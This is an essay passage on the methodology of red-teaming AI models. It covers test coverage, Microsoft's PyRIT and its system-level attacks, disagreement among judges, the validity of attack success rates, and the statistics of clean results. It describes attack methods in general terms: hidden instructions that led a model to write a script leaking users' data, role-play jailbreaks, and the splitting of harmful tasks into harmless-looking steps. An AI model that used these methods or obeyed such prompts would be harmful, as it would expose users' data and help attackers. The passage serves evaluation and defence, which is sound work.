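| Racism | 16.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Help with malicious acts | 1.0 | 21.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 0.2 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30.1 |
| Image analysis and software | 0 | less than 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 |

STAR's testers concentrated on the subjects in their instructions, while testers in the other two exercises drifted towards subjects their organisers had not singled out. This is good evidence that structured instructions help organisers control which subjects are tested. It is weaker evidence for the "improved coverage" in the paper's abstract, because a note beside the map of conversations describes STAR's overall coverage as similar to the other exercises'. The comparison also used existing datasets from different models and periods,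 so it wasn't a controlled experiment.

The last column is a greater problem for claims of broad coverage. Advice, image analysis and software made up 44 per cent of the conversations that users flagged, but only about 1 per cent of each red-teaming sample. Some of the flagged replies were probably just unhelpful, and STAR's testers couldn't upload documents as real users might, but all three exercises still barely covered these subjects. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that none of the exercises fully overlapped with real use and that broad coverage would take more work.

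They acknowledge other limits too. All the attacks were in English, and the detailed grid covered only hate speech and stereotypes, by race and gender. They stopped at five instructions because people can't keep many more in mind. They also suspected specialists would do worse if made to follow a script, and suggested giving them the instructions as a starting point instead.

The red-teaming and rating together took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes per conversation. At that pace, one conversation in each of the 60,000 cells would take about 23,000 hours, which is roughly 13 years of work for one person or a few months for a team of 50. A large developer could manage that. Adding a sixth list with ten kinds of attacker would be harder to manage, because it would multiply the cells and the hours by ten.

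### Testing the system around the model

STAR tested a model through a chat window, whereas Microsoft's red team has mostly started with the damage a finished product could do in real use and worked backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. This directs effort to where failures would matter most, rather than spreading it evenly across a grid. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both models and the applications built on them.

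Some of the weaknesses that red-teaming has found were outside the AI model. One application processed users' videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing tool. An attacker could upload a specially written file and use it to reach the company's internal resources. Testers would not have found this flaw by prompting the underlying model, however long they tried.

Other attacks depended on both the model and the software around it. In one operation, the testers used instructions in a language that was rare in the model's training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions. Running the script gave them users' private data. Each step might look minor in a test of a single component.

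Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, distinguishes between a model, a product built on it, and a system that also includes the users and their surroundings. Its researchers say that parts of a product that are safe separately can be dangerous together, like some household cleaners. They want red teams to test products against specific safety requirements, because a reply that is acceptable from a writing tool may be dangerous from a medical adviser. They also want red teams to test the monitoring by trying to complete a harmful task without setting off an alarm.

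Testing a whole system increases the number of cases to cover. An agent that reads email and web pages can be attacked through any message or page it opens, so the test grid needs new lists for tools, permissions and sources of content. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, argues in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the results.

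Realistic testing can itself be dangerous. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. A company that pauses such tests, even for good reasons, has less evidence about how its models behave online.

System-level work can deal with many inputs at once. Microsoft's product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. If the isolation holds, it blocks that route for every video file, including untested ones. The testers then have to examine the barrier, which is a much smaller job than examining every file. No similar barrier can stop a chat assistant from giving bad advice, because giving advice is its purpose.

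Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", citing well-funded attackers, human error and changing rules. Even if a company could guarantee that a model followed an agreed set of rules, people would later want different ones. A complete list of harms could therefore become incomplete even if the model stayed the same.

### What automation adds

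Microsoft found that manual testing alone could not keep up with the number of products it had to test. Its red team built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that can rewrite a prompt in many forms, run known attack strategies and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that PyRIT lets them examine far more of the risks than they could by hand. It also lets them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

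Automation is especially good at varying one factor while keeping the others fixed. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, used simulated users to hold 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths: one, three, five and seven turns. Human testers would find 5,200 conversations tedious, and they would probably change their approach as they learned. The EPFL researchers also used an automated attacker, which split each harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Under this attack, some agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as they did in tests with a single request.

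More conversations create more work for the judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI judges can handle simple questions, such as whether a reply contains sexually explicit content, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Anthropic warns, according to Business Standard, that an automated judge may pass a reply containing harmful information because the reply also includes a warning. Suppose a company runs 100 automated conversations in each of the 60,000 cells. At ten minutes per conversation, experts would need a million hours to check all six million. The company would have to rely on samples or on automated judges, and if a judge makes the same mistake throughout a cell, running more conversations there won't correct it.

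Automation does not supply the list of categories to test. In *CompanionSafe*, the simulated user receives a category of harm to aim for, and PyRIT's users start with their own objective. Microsoft's team began to examine automated scams because its members noticed that newer models might be more persuasive than existing chatbots. They then showed that a jailbroken model connected to speech software could conduct a scam by voice. An AI model could also suggest some good new categories, but the longer list could still have gaps.

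## Whether two red teams would find the same flaws

Suppose the company with the chat assistant hires a second team of 50 for another 1,000 hours, without telling them what the first team found. The first team logged 12 failures. The second logs 15, only four of which the first team had also found. A critic could say the results depend on whom the company hired, and a defender could reply that the company now knows about 23 failures instead of 12.

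Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the critic some support in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They note that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming can produce "reliable and reproducible results", and that a team's make-up and instructions can significantly change the outcome.

Two red teams that report different flaws may have attacked different things, attacked with different skill, or judged similar replies differently. In a direct test, matched human teams would attack the same model separately. Much of the evidence is less direct, covering one explanation at a time and sometimes using AI models in place of human attackers.

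### What the instructions tell testers to attack

In psychology, a framing effect occurs when the wording of a problem changes people's answers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues looked for a similar effect in red-teaming (*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 2026).

They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 using manual attacks and 190 using automated ones. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some never explained what would count as harmful, while others defined a list of categories. Two exercises testing the same system for the same kind of harm could have instructions with almost nothing in common.

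The experiment started with five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic and Meta had written for human testers. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only that category, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added a particular poison.

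The same AI model then wrote 100 attack prompts from each version, and software refined the prompts before using them on five target models. That made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable replies. Another AI model scored each reply out of ten for harmful compliance, and a score of six or more counted as a success. The table gives the average results for all five targets.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (per cent) |
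|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3, medium 16.1, high 17.3 |
| Length | Short 18.0, medium 14.9, long 19.2 |
| Worked examples | With 21.7, without 14.4 |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1, without 18.7 |

The small differences in the first row hide larger ones. As the instructions became more detailed, the success rate for harm to autonomy fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent, while the rate for psychological harm fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, attacks seeking physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time with the vaguest instructions and 5.3 per cent with the most detailed.

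Feffer, Qian and colleagues also found that, on average, changing the kind of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Starting from a success rate of 17 per cent, those factors would raise it to about 20 and 21 per cent. A customer comparing two companies' results could therefore mistake a difference in instructions for a difference in safety.

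These effects are real but modest. Even with the target model included, the factors in the statistical analysis explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. The examples and definitions came with the five original documents, so the apparent effects of examples and definitions may be due to some other feature of those documents. The results still held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

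The larger doubt is whether people would react as the AI attacker did. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make the AI attacker refuse, which would not be a problem with a paid human tester. A definition might help people by showing them what to look for. The experiment is good evidence that instructions can change results, but weak evidence about which would work best for a human team.

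Testers with open instructions have to decide what to look for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red-teaming with the early moderation of social media. Platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced, because some kinds of harm seemed more obvious to staff than others. The essay offers a historical parallel rather than a measurement, but it gives a plausible reason why a team of engineers and a team of volunteers might attack the same model differently. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming within organisations, found that testers had limited contact with users and that the same people often attacked the system and repaired it. Such testers may know the software well but know little about how it fails in ordinary use.

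### How well the testers attack

Testers on the same red team can differ widely in output and skill. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and told them to "make the AI behave badly". About 50 of them produced roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's 38,961 published attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. A similar crowd that lacked a few of the busiest or most skilful testers could have produced quite different results.

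Pay affected the attacks too. Most workers earned a fixed amount for each set of five conversations, so they had a reason to work quickly. Some used a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. Each of these requests counted as an attack, but the later ones probably revealed little new.

Anthropic's own staff found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset. In one, they asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it produced harmful replies in that role. The researchers also saw no attacks that asked for harmful computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. They thought domain experts might have tried this, but so might the same crowdworkers if the instructions had mentioned it. The dataset can't show whether these attacks were missing because of the testers'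 skills or their instructions.

Attackers of unequal skill can still provide useful evidence about which of several models is harder to attack, if the study is designed to account for their differences. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking, so no model was likely to face only the best attackers. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. If a company instead compares this year's experts with last year's crowdworkers, a difference in results could come from the attackers rather than the models.

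### What the judges count as a success

Ganguli and colleagues measured attack success in the same conversations in two ways, and one of their main conclusions depended on which measure they used. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend in how hard models were to attack as they grew, while an automated judge's scores showed that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack with size.

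The researchers also tested whether people agreed on how successful an attack was. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 randomly sampled attacks on two of the models, using a five-point scale. The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

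Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. If reviewers would agree by chance on 60 per cent of the conversations, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 82 per cent. Some of the disagreement may have come from lack of knowledge, since, as the researchers point out, people who know no chemistry can't easily tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

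Each automated judge applies the same rule every time, but the rules differ between judges. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight automated judges from earlier research assess the same replies. The replies came from two automated attacks on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests. One of the researchers also labelled the replies to the weaker attack by hand.

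The researcher counted 5.0 per cent of Llama 3's 520 replies to that attack as successes, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. One judge rated Llama 2 as the weaker model, though by a margin small enough to be chance, and another rated Llama 3 as the weaker. The judge with the lowest figure had missed many replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. The judge with the highest figure had mostly counted refusals by mistake, apparently because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

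All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 hand-labelled replies, but 918 of those were replies they all counted as failed attacks. The 112 replies on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 successful attacks the researcher had found. When successful attacks are rare, judges can therefore agree on nearly all replies while disagreeing about most of the successful attacks.

When the difference was large, all eight judges agreed that the stronger attack was more successful than the weaker one, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Wan and colleagues relied on one person's labels, which they treat as a reference point rather than the truth. Still, the study gives good reason to distrust a claim that one model is safer than another by two or three percentage points, unless the result holds under several judges.

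Many researchers don't report what they counted as harmful. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the automated judge.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They start with the example of a medical trial in which 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for three years. Doctors care about that figure because it may help them predict how future patients will do. An attack success rate likewise matters mainly as an estimate of something beyond the attacks in the test.

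To say what it estimates, the testers have to specify three things:

1. The success criteria, which determine which replies count as undesirable. Ideally, these match what an expert applying the company's policy would decide.
2. The distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want from the model and how often they want each thing.
3. The conditions of attack, such as the attackers' information, resources and methods.

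They also need a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal. Once these are all fixed, an attacker has a true probability of achieving a goal drawn from the distribution, and the attack success rate estimates that probability.

Comparing two rates is therefore valid only if they estimate probabilities that it makes sense to compare and each estimate is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues call these requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Running more attacks can reduce random error but won't help meet either requirement. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would be misleading however many patients it had.

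A reported success rate depends heavily on how a company counts repeated attempts. Suppose a prompt has a 1 per cent chance of working on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. After 392 attempts, it is about 98 per cent. A company could therefore correctly report a success rate of 1, 63 or 98 per cent for the same prompt and model, depending on whether it measures success per attempt, within 100 attempts or within 392.

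Chouldechova and colleagues draw on a published comparison of two automated attacks, which reported success rates of 89 per cent for one and 31 per cent for the other. The first attack had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the second had a single reply after its software had finished refining the prompt. The figures don't establish which attack is better, because the first had far more chances to succeed.

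In another test, they used no jailbreak and sent each of 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, using a setting that makes replies much more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about 50 tries each, and the best achieved 88 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent power may have come from repetition.

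An average success rate also doesn't show how much repetition will help. If two out of ten requests always work and the other eight never do, the average is 20 per cent, and the attacker will achieve two goals however often he tries. If each request works a fifth of the time, the average is the same, but he will almost certainly achieve all ten goals within 50 tries at each. Human attackers complicate this because they learn from failed attempts. A report on a human campaign should therefore state how many attempts the testers made at each goal, as well as how many goals they achieved.

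Success rates may be inaccurate even when they use the same rule for repetition. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without doing anything wrong. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

Mistakes by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be:

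measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge labels 76 per cent of successful attacks and 16 per cent of failed ones as successes, giving a measured success rate of 46 per cent. On the second, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent, giving a measured success rate of 60 per cent. The second system looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

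False alarms matter even more when real failures are rare. In the invented campaign of 4,000 conversations, 12 were failures, or 0.3 per cent. A judge that found all 12 but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other conversations would add about 40 false failures and raise the measured rate to 1.3 per cent. People could correct this by checking the flagged conversations, but that check would not find failures the judge had missed.

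### Searching and measuring

Two red teams that find different flaws in the same model may both be correct, just as two birdwatchers in the same forest may list different species, and their combined findings tell us more than either team's alone. Critics who call red-teaming inconsistent often treat it as a measurement, where two different results for the same quantity mean that at least one is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt much red-teaming from their own criticism because its purpose is often to provide an "existence proof" that a model can misbehave rather than to measure how often it does.

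Recent studies of AI models that search for software bugs give some idea of how much separate searches can add to each other. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a test in which 24 combinations of model and settings each searched twice. Depending on the model, between 35 and 83 per cent of the confirmed flaws found in either run were found in both. Together, the searches found the causes of 265 security flaws, but the best combination found only 160 of them in its two runs.

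*HoF-Bench* (2026) used 95 known vulnerabilities, so its researchers could see what every search had missed. Four searches by the best model found 65 of them, only slightly fewer than the 68 that one search by each of four leading models would find on average. Using a mix of models could also save money, since twelve searches by three cheaper models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, about half the cost of the best model's four searches. The 40 searches in the main set, run by ten models, all missed the same 11 vulnerabilities.

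These searches differ from human red-teaming of a chat assistant because the searchers were AI models, and because confirming a software bug is usually easier than deciding whether a reply is harmful. Human teams might also differ from one another more than AI models do, since people can bring different languages, professions and experiences. Still, the results show that a search can be useful even when repeating it would produce a different list.

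For a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible, perfect agreement between two teams would be slightly disappointing, because the second team would have found nothing new. Disagreement gives the company more to fix, but it also proves that each team missed flaws the other found. (Statisticians can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain, if they make assumptions about how the teams searched.)

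Making red-teaming more consistent can narrow the search. If a company gave both teams the same 200 prompts and the same judge, they would probably report nearly the same failures. This would be a better measurement, but neither team would be likely to discover an attack outside those 200. A company that wants both a reliable failure rate and new discoveries should run a fixed test alongside an open search and report the results separately.

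### What disagreement does to each claim

A claim to have found specific flaws holds up under almost any disagreement between red teams, because the first team's 12 failures are in its logs whether or not the second team found them too. Disagreement between judges weakens the claim more, since a stricter judge might accept only nine of the 12. The company can address this by publishing its criteria and, where it is safe, the conversations.

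A claim about effort also remains true, but readers can easily infer too much from it. The first team needed about 83 hours per failure and the second about 67, so neither figure is a fixed property of the assistant. The company should report the team's instructions along with its skill, access and hours. Feffer, Qian and colleagues suggest describing the main features of the instructions, such as their length and whether they included examples, if the exact wording might help attackers.

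Measurement errors are the biggest problem for claims about failure rates. If competent judges can't agree on which replies are failures, or if one tester had a single attempt and another had 50, the company can't support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" by counting more conversations. But if two open searches find different flaws, that doesn't undermine a rate that came from a separate random sample with clear criteria.

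A second red team may find a failure on an item where the first team found none. The first team's listed-coverage claim is still true because it did test the item, but its test was too weak to find the flaw.

Disagreement between searches weakens a claim of comprehensive coverage more than any other kind of claim. If one of the second team's 11 new failures was serious and came from a kind of attack the first team never tried, the first team had not examined every way the assistant could cause serious harm. Agreement between the teams would not have proved the claim either. Two crowds like Anthropic's, working from the same instructions, might both have reported no problem with harmful code because nobody in either crowd had asked the assistant for any.

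## What it proves when a red team finds nothing

Suppose the company's next campaign takes another 1,000 hours and the testers find no failures. The assistant may have become much safer, or the testers may have lacked the skill to break it or never asked about the subjects it handles badly. The result's value as evidence of safety depends mainly on how likely the campaign was to find a flaw if one existed.

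### Dijkstra's saying and its exceptions

Testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He also made the point at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, covered in *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970). At the same conference, the American computer scientist Alan Perlis was more hopeful. He thought a number of well-studied test cases would be enough, and that the problem was finding the right ones.

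Dijkstra was right that one failed test proves a program has a bug, and that a program can pass a thousand tests and still fail on the next input. But he knew of exceptions, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a program accepts only a limited number of inputs, testers can try them all. Even when the inputs are unlimited, tests can rule out bugs for the inputs tried.

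Neither exception helps much with a language model. Trying everything is slow even for simple arithmetic. There are 2^54 ways to multiply two 27-bit numbers, and a computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 570 years. A language model accepts far more inputs than that, and because its replies vary, one refusal does not show that it will always refuse the same prompt.

Perlis's hope has some mathematical support. *Toward a theory of test data selection* proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors, but the proof is useful in practice only if testers can show that their tests are reliable. They can do this for the program that looks only at a number's last digit, but not for a language model.

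Dijkstra's saying is about proof, but people often act on weaker evidence. A negative result from a good medical test is a reason to worry less, even though it does not prove that the patient is healthy.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

Suppose an outside observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant has a particular flaw, such as giving working instructions for a certain crime to anyone who asks in the right way. Of 100 such assistants, 50 would have the flaw. A red team with an 80 per cent chance of finding it would catch 40 of those and miss 10. It would also find nothing in the 50 assistants without the flaw. That makes 60 clean results, 10 of them for assistants that have the flaw, so the probability of the flaw after a clean result is 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent.

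A team with only a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw would catch ten and miss 40. It would produce 90 clean results, 40 of them wrong, so a clean result would lower the probability of the flaw only from 50 to about 44 per cent. Both teams could truthfully report in a system card that they found nothing.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *s* is the probability of the flaw before the test and *d* is the chance that the test would detect it:

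probability after a clean result = *s*(1 − *d*) / (*s*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *s*)

Statisticians often summarise the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, which here is the chance of a clean result if the flaw exists divided by the chance of a clean result if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.2 for the better team and 0.8 for the weaker one. A ratio of 1 would mean the clean result was no evidence.

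The starting probability also matters. An observer who was 90 per cent sure of the flaw should still be 64 per cent sure after a clean result from the better team. For large software systems, there is good reason to start even higher. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of a hacking contest in which one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, although Google has a highly regarded red team. If someone is 99 per cent sure that a new browser has some serious flaw, a clean result from the better team should lower that only to about 95 per cent.

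The same applies to AI models, since all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined found harmful behaviour. Finding nothing adds little support to the broad claim that a model has no serious flaws, because that claim was so unlikely to begin with. It can add far more support to a narrow claim about one kind of harm, especially if the testers concentrated on that harm.

A clean result from a second team of the same quality would lower the probability from 17 to about 4 per cent, but only if the two teams' chances of missing the flaw were independent. Teams with similar training and the same instructions tend to miss the same things, so the second result usually provides less evidence than the first.

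### The rule of three

A company may be less interested in whether a flaw exists than in how often the model fails. Suppose that each of *n* trials has the same probability *p* of ending in failure, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another. The chance that all *n* trials come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean run would be. To find the rate at which it would happen only 5 per cent of the time, set

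(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three: if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who published it in a medical journal in 1983 under the title *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

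The "95 per cent" means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one run in 20 would find no failures. It is not the probability that this particular model is below the limit, which would also depend on how likely that seemed before the test.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 3/520 on its failure rate. The exact calculation gives 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174 requests.

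A failure rate of one in 174 could still produce many harmful replies if the chat assistant is popular. Suppose its users hold ten million conversations a day, and one in 1,000 contains a request like those in AdvBench, for a total of 10,000 such requests a day. At that failure rate, the assistant would give about 57 harmful replies a day, or about 21,000 a year. The true number might be zero, but the clean run of 520 prompts can't rule out 57 a day at the usual level of confidence. To bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need about 30,000 clean trials. The acceptable limit depends on the type of harm, since 57 rude jokes a day may be tolerable, while even one set of usable weapon instructions a year may be too many.

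To claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations end in failure, the invented company needs a random sample of just under 3,000 conversations with no failures. If the judges find one failure, the sample has to grow to about 4,700.

### How many clean prompts it takes

Kaur combines the two approaches and asks how much a clean run should shift belief from one failure rate to a lower one. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security firm. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check, but the assumptions may not fit a real test.

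The calculation compares a model with failure rate *p* to a model that fails half as often, because according to Kaur a 50 per cent reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. For an observer who thought the two rates equally likely, a clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 44 per cent, the same as after a clean result from the red team with a 20 per cent chance of success. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 prompts give a ratio of about 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent.

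The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts needed to reach four standards of evidence, for four values of the higher rate.

| What a clean run achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5 per cent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
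| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time failures become ten times rarer, the test has to be about ten times larger. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to meet every standard in the table for failures at 1 in 100, but none for failures at 1 in 10,000. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass a test of that size 81 per cent of the time.

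How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That regulator should require the evidence in the last row of the table. This takes 915 prompts for failures at a rate of 1 in 100, which is easily manageable, but more than 92,000 for failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

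Kaur's two main theorems follow from these sums. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, there is a boundary failure rate, which is about 1 in 72,000 for the weakest standard in the table. When failures are more common than this, a clean run within the trial limit can at least halve the odds of the higher rate, but when they are rarer, no such run can, however varied the prompts. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for the rarest harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

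The impossibility depends on the assumed budget. A company that could run and reliably judge ten million prompts would move the boundary to about 1 in 7 million. The comparison is also demanding, since distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero takes only about half as many prompts as distinguishing it from 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows which side of the boundary the most serious harms fall on. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below it, because the rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

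Kaur compares a model that fails once in 100 prompts with one that fails once in 200, and calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single failure. But both results favour the safer model, because even a single failure is fewer than either model would normally produce. The first would fail about five times in 520 prompts, and the second between two and three times. The calculation therefore does not mean that a clean run can cancel out a failure found elsewhere. A harmful reply that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, and 10,000 refusals would not disprove that.

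### Why a whole campaign may be one trial

These calculations are for benchmarks, whereas human red-teamers choose each prompt based on the last reply. Kaur counts 100 prompts sent this way by one expert as a single trial, and evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by treating them as 100 independent trials. If the expert misjudges at the start what kind of approach might work, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. A second independent trial would need a different person to start again without knowing anything about the first attempt.

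The result of the invented campaign depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If all 4,000 conversations had come out clean and the company counted each as an independent trial, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,300. If the 50 testers worked entirely separately, the company might count 50 trials instead. The exact limit would then be about 6 per cent, but it would apply to the chance that a tester of this kind breaks the assistant in 20 hours. If the testers shared their discoveries as they went along, the whole campaign was one trial. The company could then say only that the chance of such a campaign finding a failure is below 95 per cent, a limit too weak to be useful.

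Counting a campaign as one trial doesn't make the individual prompts worthless. A patient, skilled team has a much better chance of finding a flaw than someone who sends 520 fixed prompts, and Kaur's formula rewards that. Replace the two failure rates with the chance that the campaign would get harmful output from an unsafe model, *u*, and from an acceptable one, *a*. After *n* separate clean campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

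((1 − *u*) / (1 − *a*))^*n*

Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is then about 0.11 times as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this ratio when the higher of the two failure rates being compared is 1 in 1,000. Kaur chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real team.

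A red team's failure to find anything can be weak evidence of safety even if the team usually succeeds against unsafe models. Suppose experts can get something objectionable out of 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. They would fail against 10 per cent of unsafe models and 15 per cent of acceptable ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. If they fail, an observer who began at 50 per cent should still put the chance that the model is unsafe at 40 per cent. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would not distinguish this team from one that succeeds just as often against unsafe models but rarely against acceptable ones.

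### Testing the testers

A company can test its red team with a positive control, a system known to have the flaw the team is looking for. Chemists do the same when they run a test on a sample known to contain the substance they want to detect. If the test doesn't react, they know not to trust a negative result on other samples. *HoF-Bench* used known vulnerabilities in this way to test AI models that search software for bugs.

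For the chat assistant, the company could make a copy with a known weakness and give it to several teams without telling them which version they had. If eight of ten teams found the weakness, the company could estimate that a similar team has an 80 per cent chance of finding a similar flaw. With only ten teams, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If the company had put the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent before testing, a clean result could lower it to anywhere between 36 and about 2 per cent, depending on the true success rate.

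A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. A copy of the model with a whole safeguard switched off might fail on thousands of prompts, while a natural flaw might appear only in long conversations in one language. The company should therefore use controls with several kinds of flaws, including some that its own staff found hard to find.

The company also needs to know how often its testers would report a failure in an acceptable model. This rate is harder to estimate, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Where no good estimate exists, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which makes the clean result look weaker. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against these models.

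A reader can't judge how much a clean result is worth without an estimate of the team's chance of finding a flaw if there was one. That chance could have been 80 per cent or 20 per cent. Describing the testers' experience and hours helps a little, but it doesn't establish that they would have found a flaw.

### Where the sums stop applying

#### Prompts that resemble each other

Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *r* is the correlation between outcomes for prompts from the same template.

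With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A benchmark of 520 prompts then provides about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 1 in 174 to about 1 in 50. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and recommends statistical models that handle the correlation directly.

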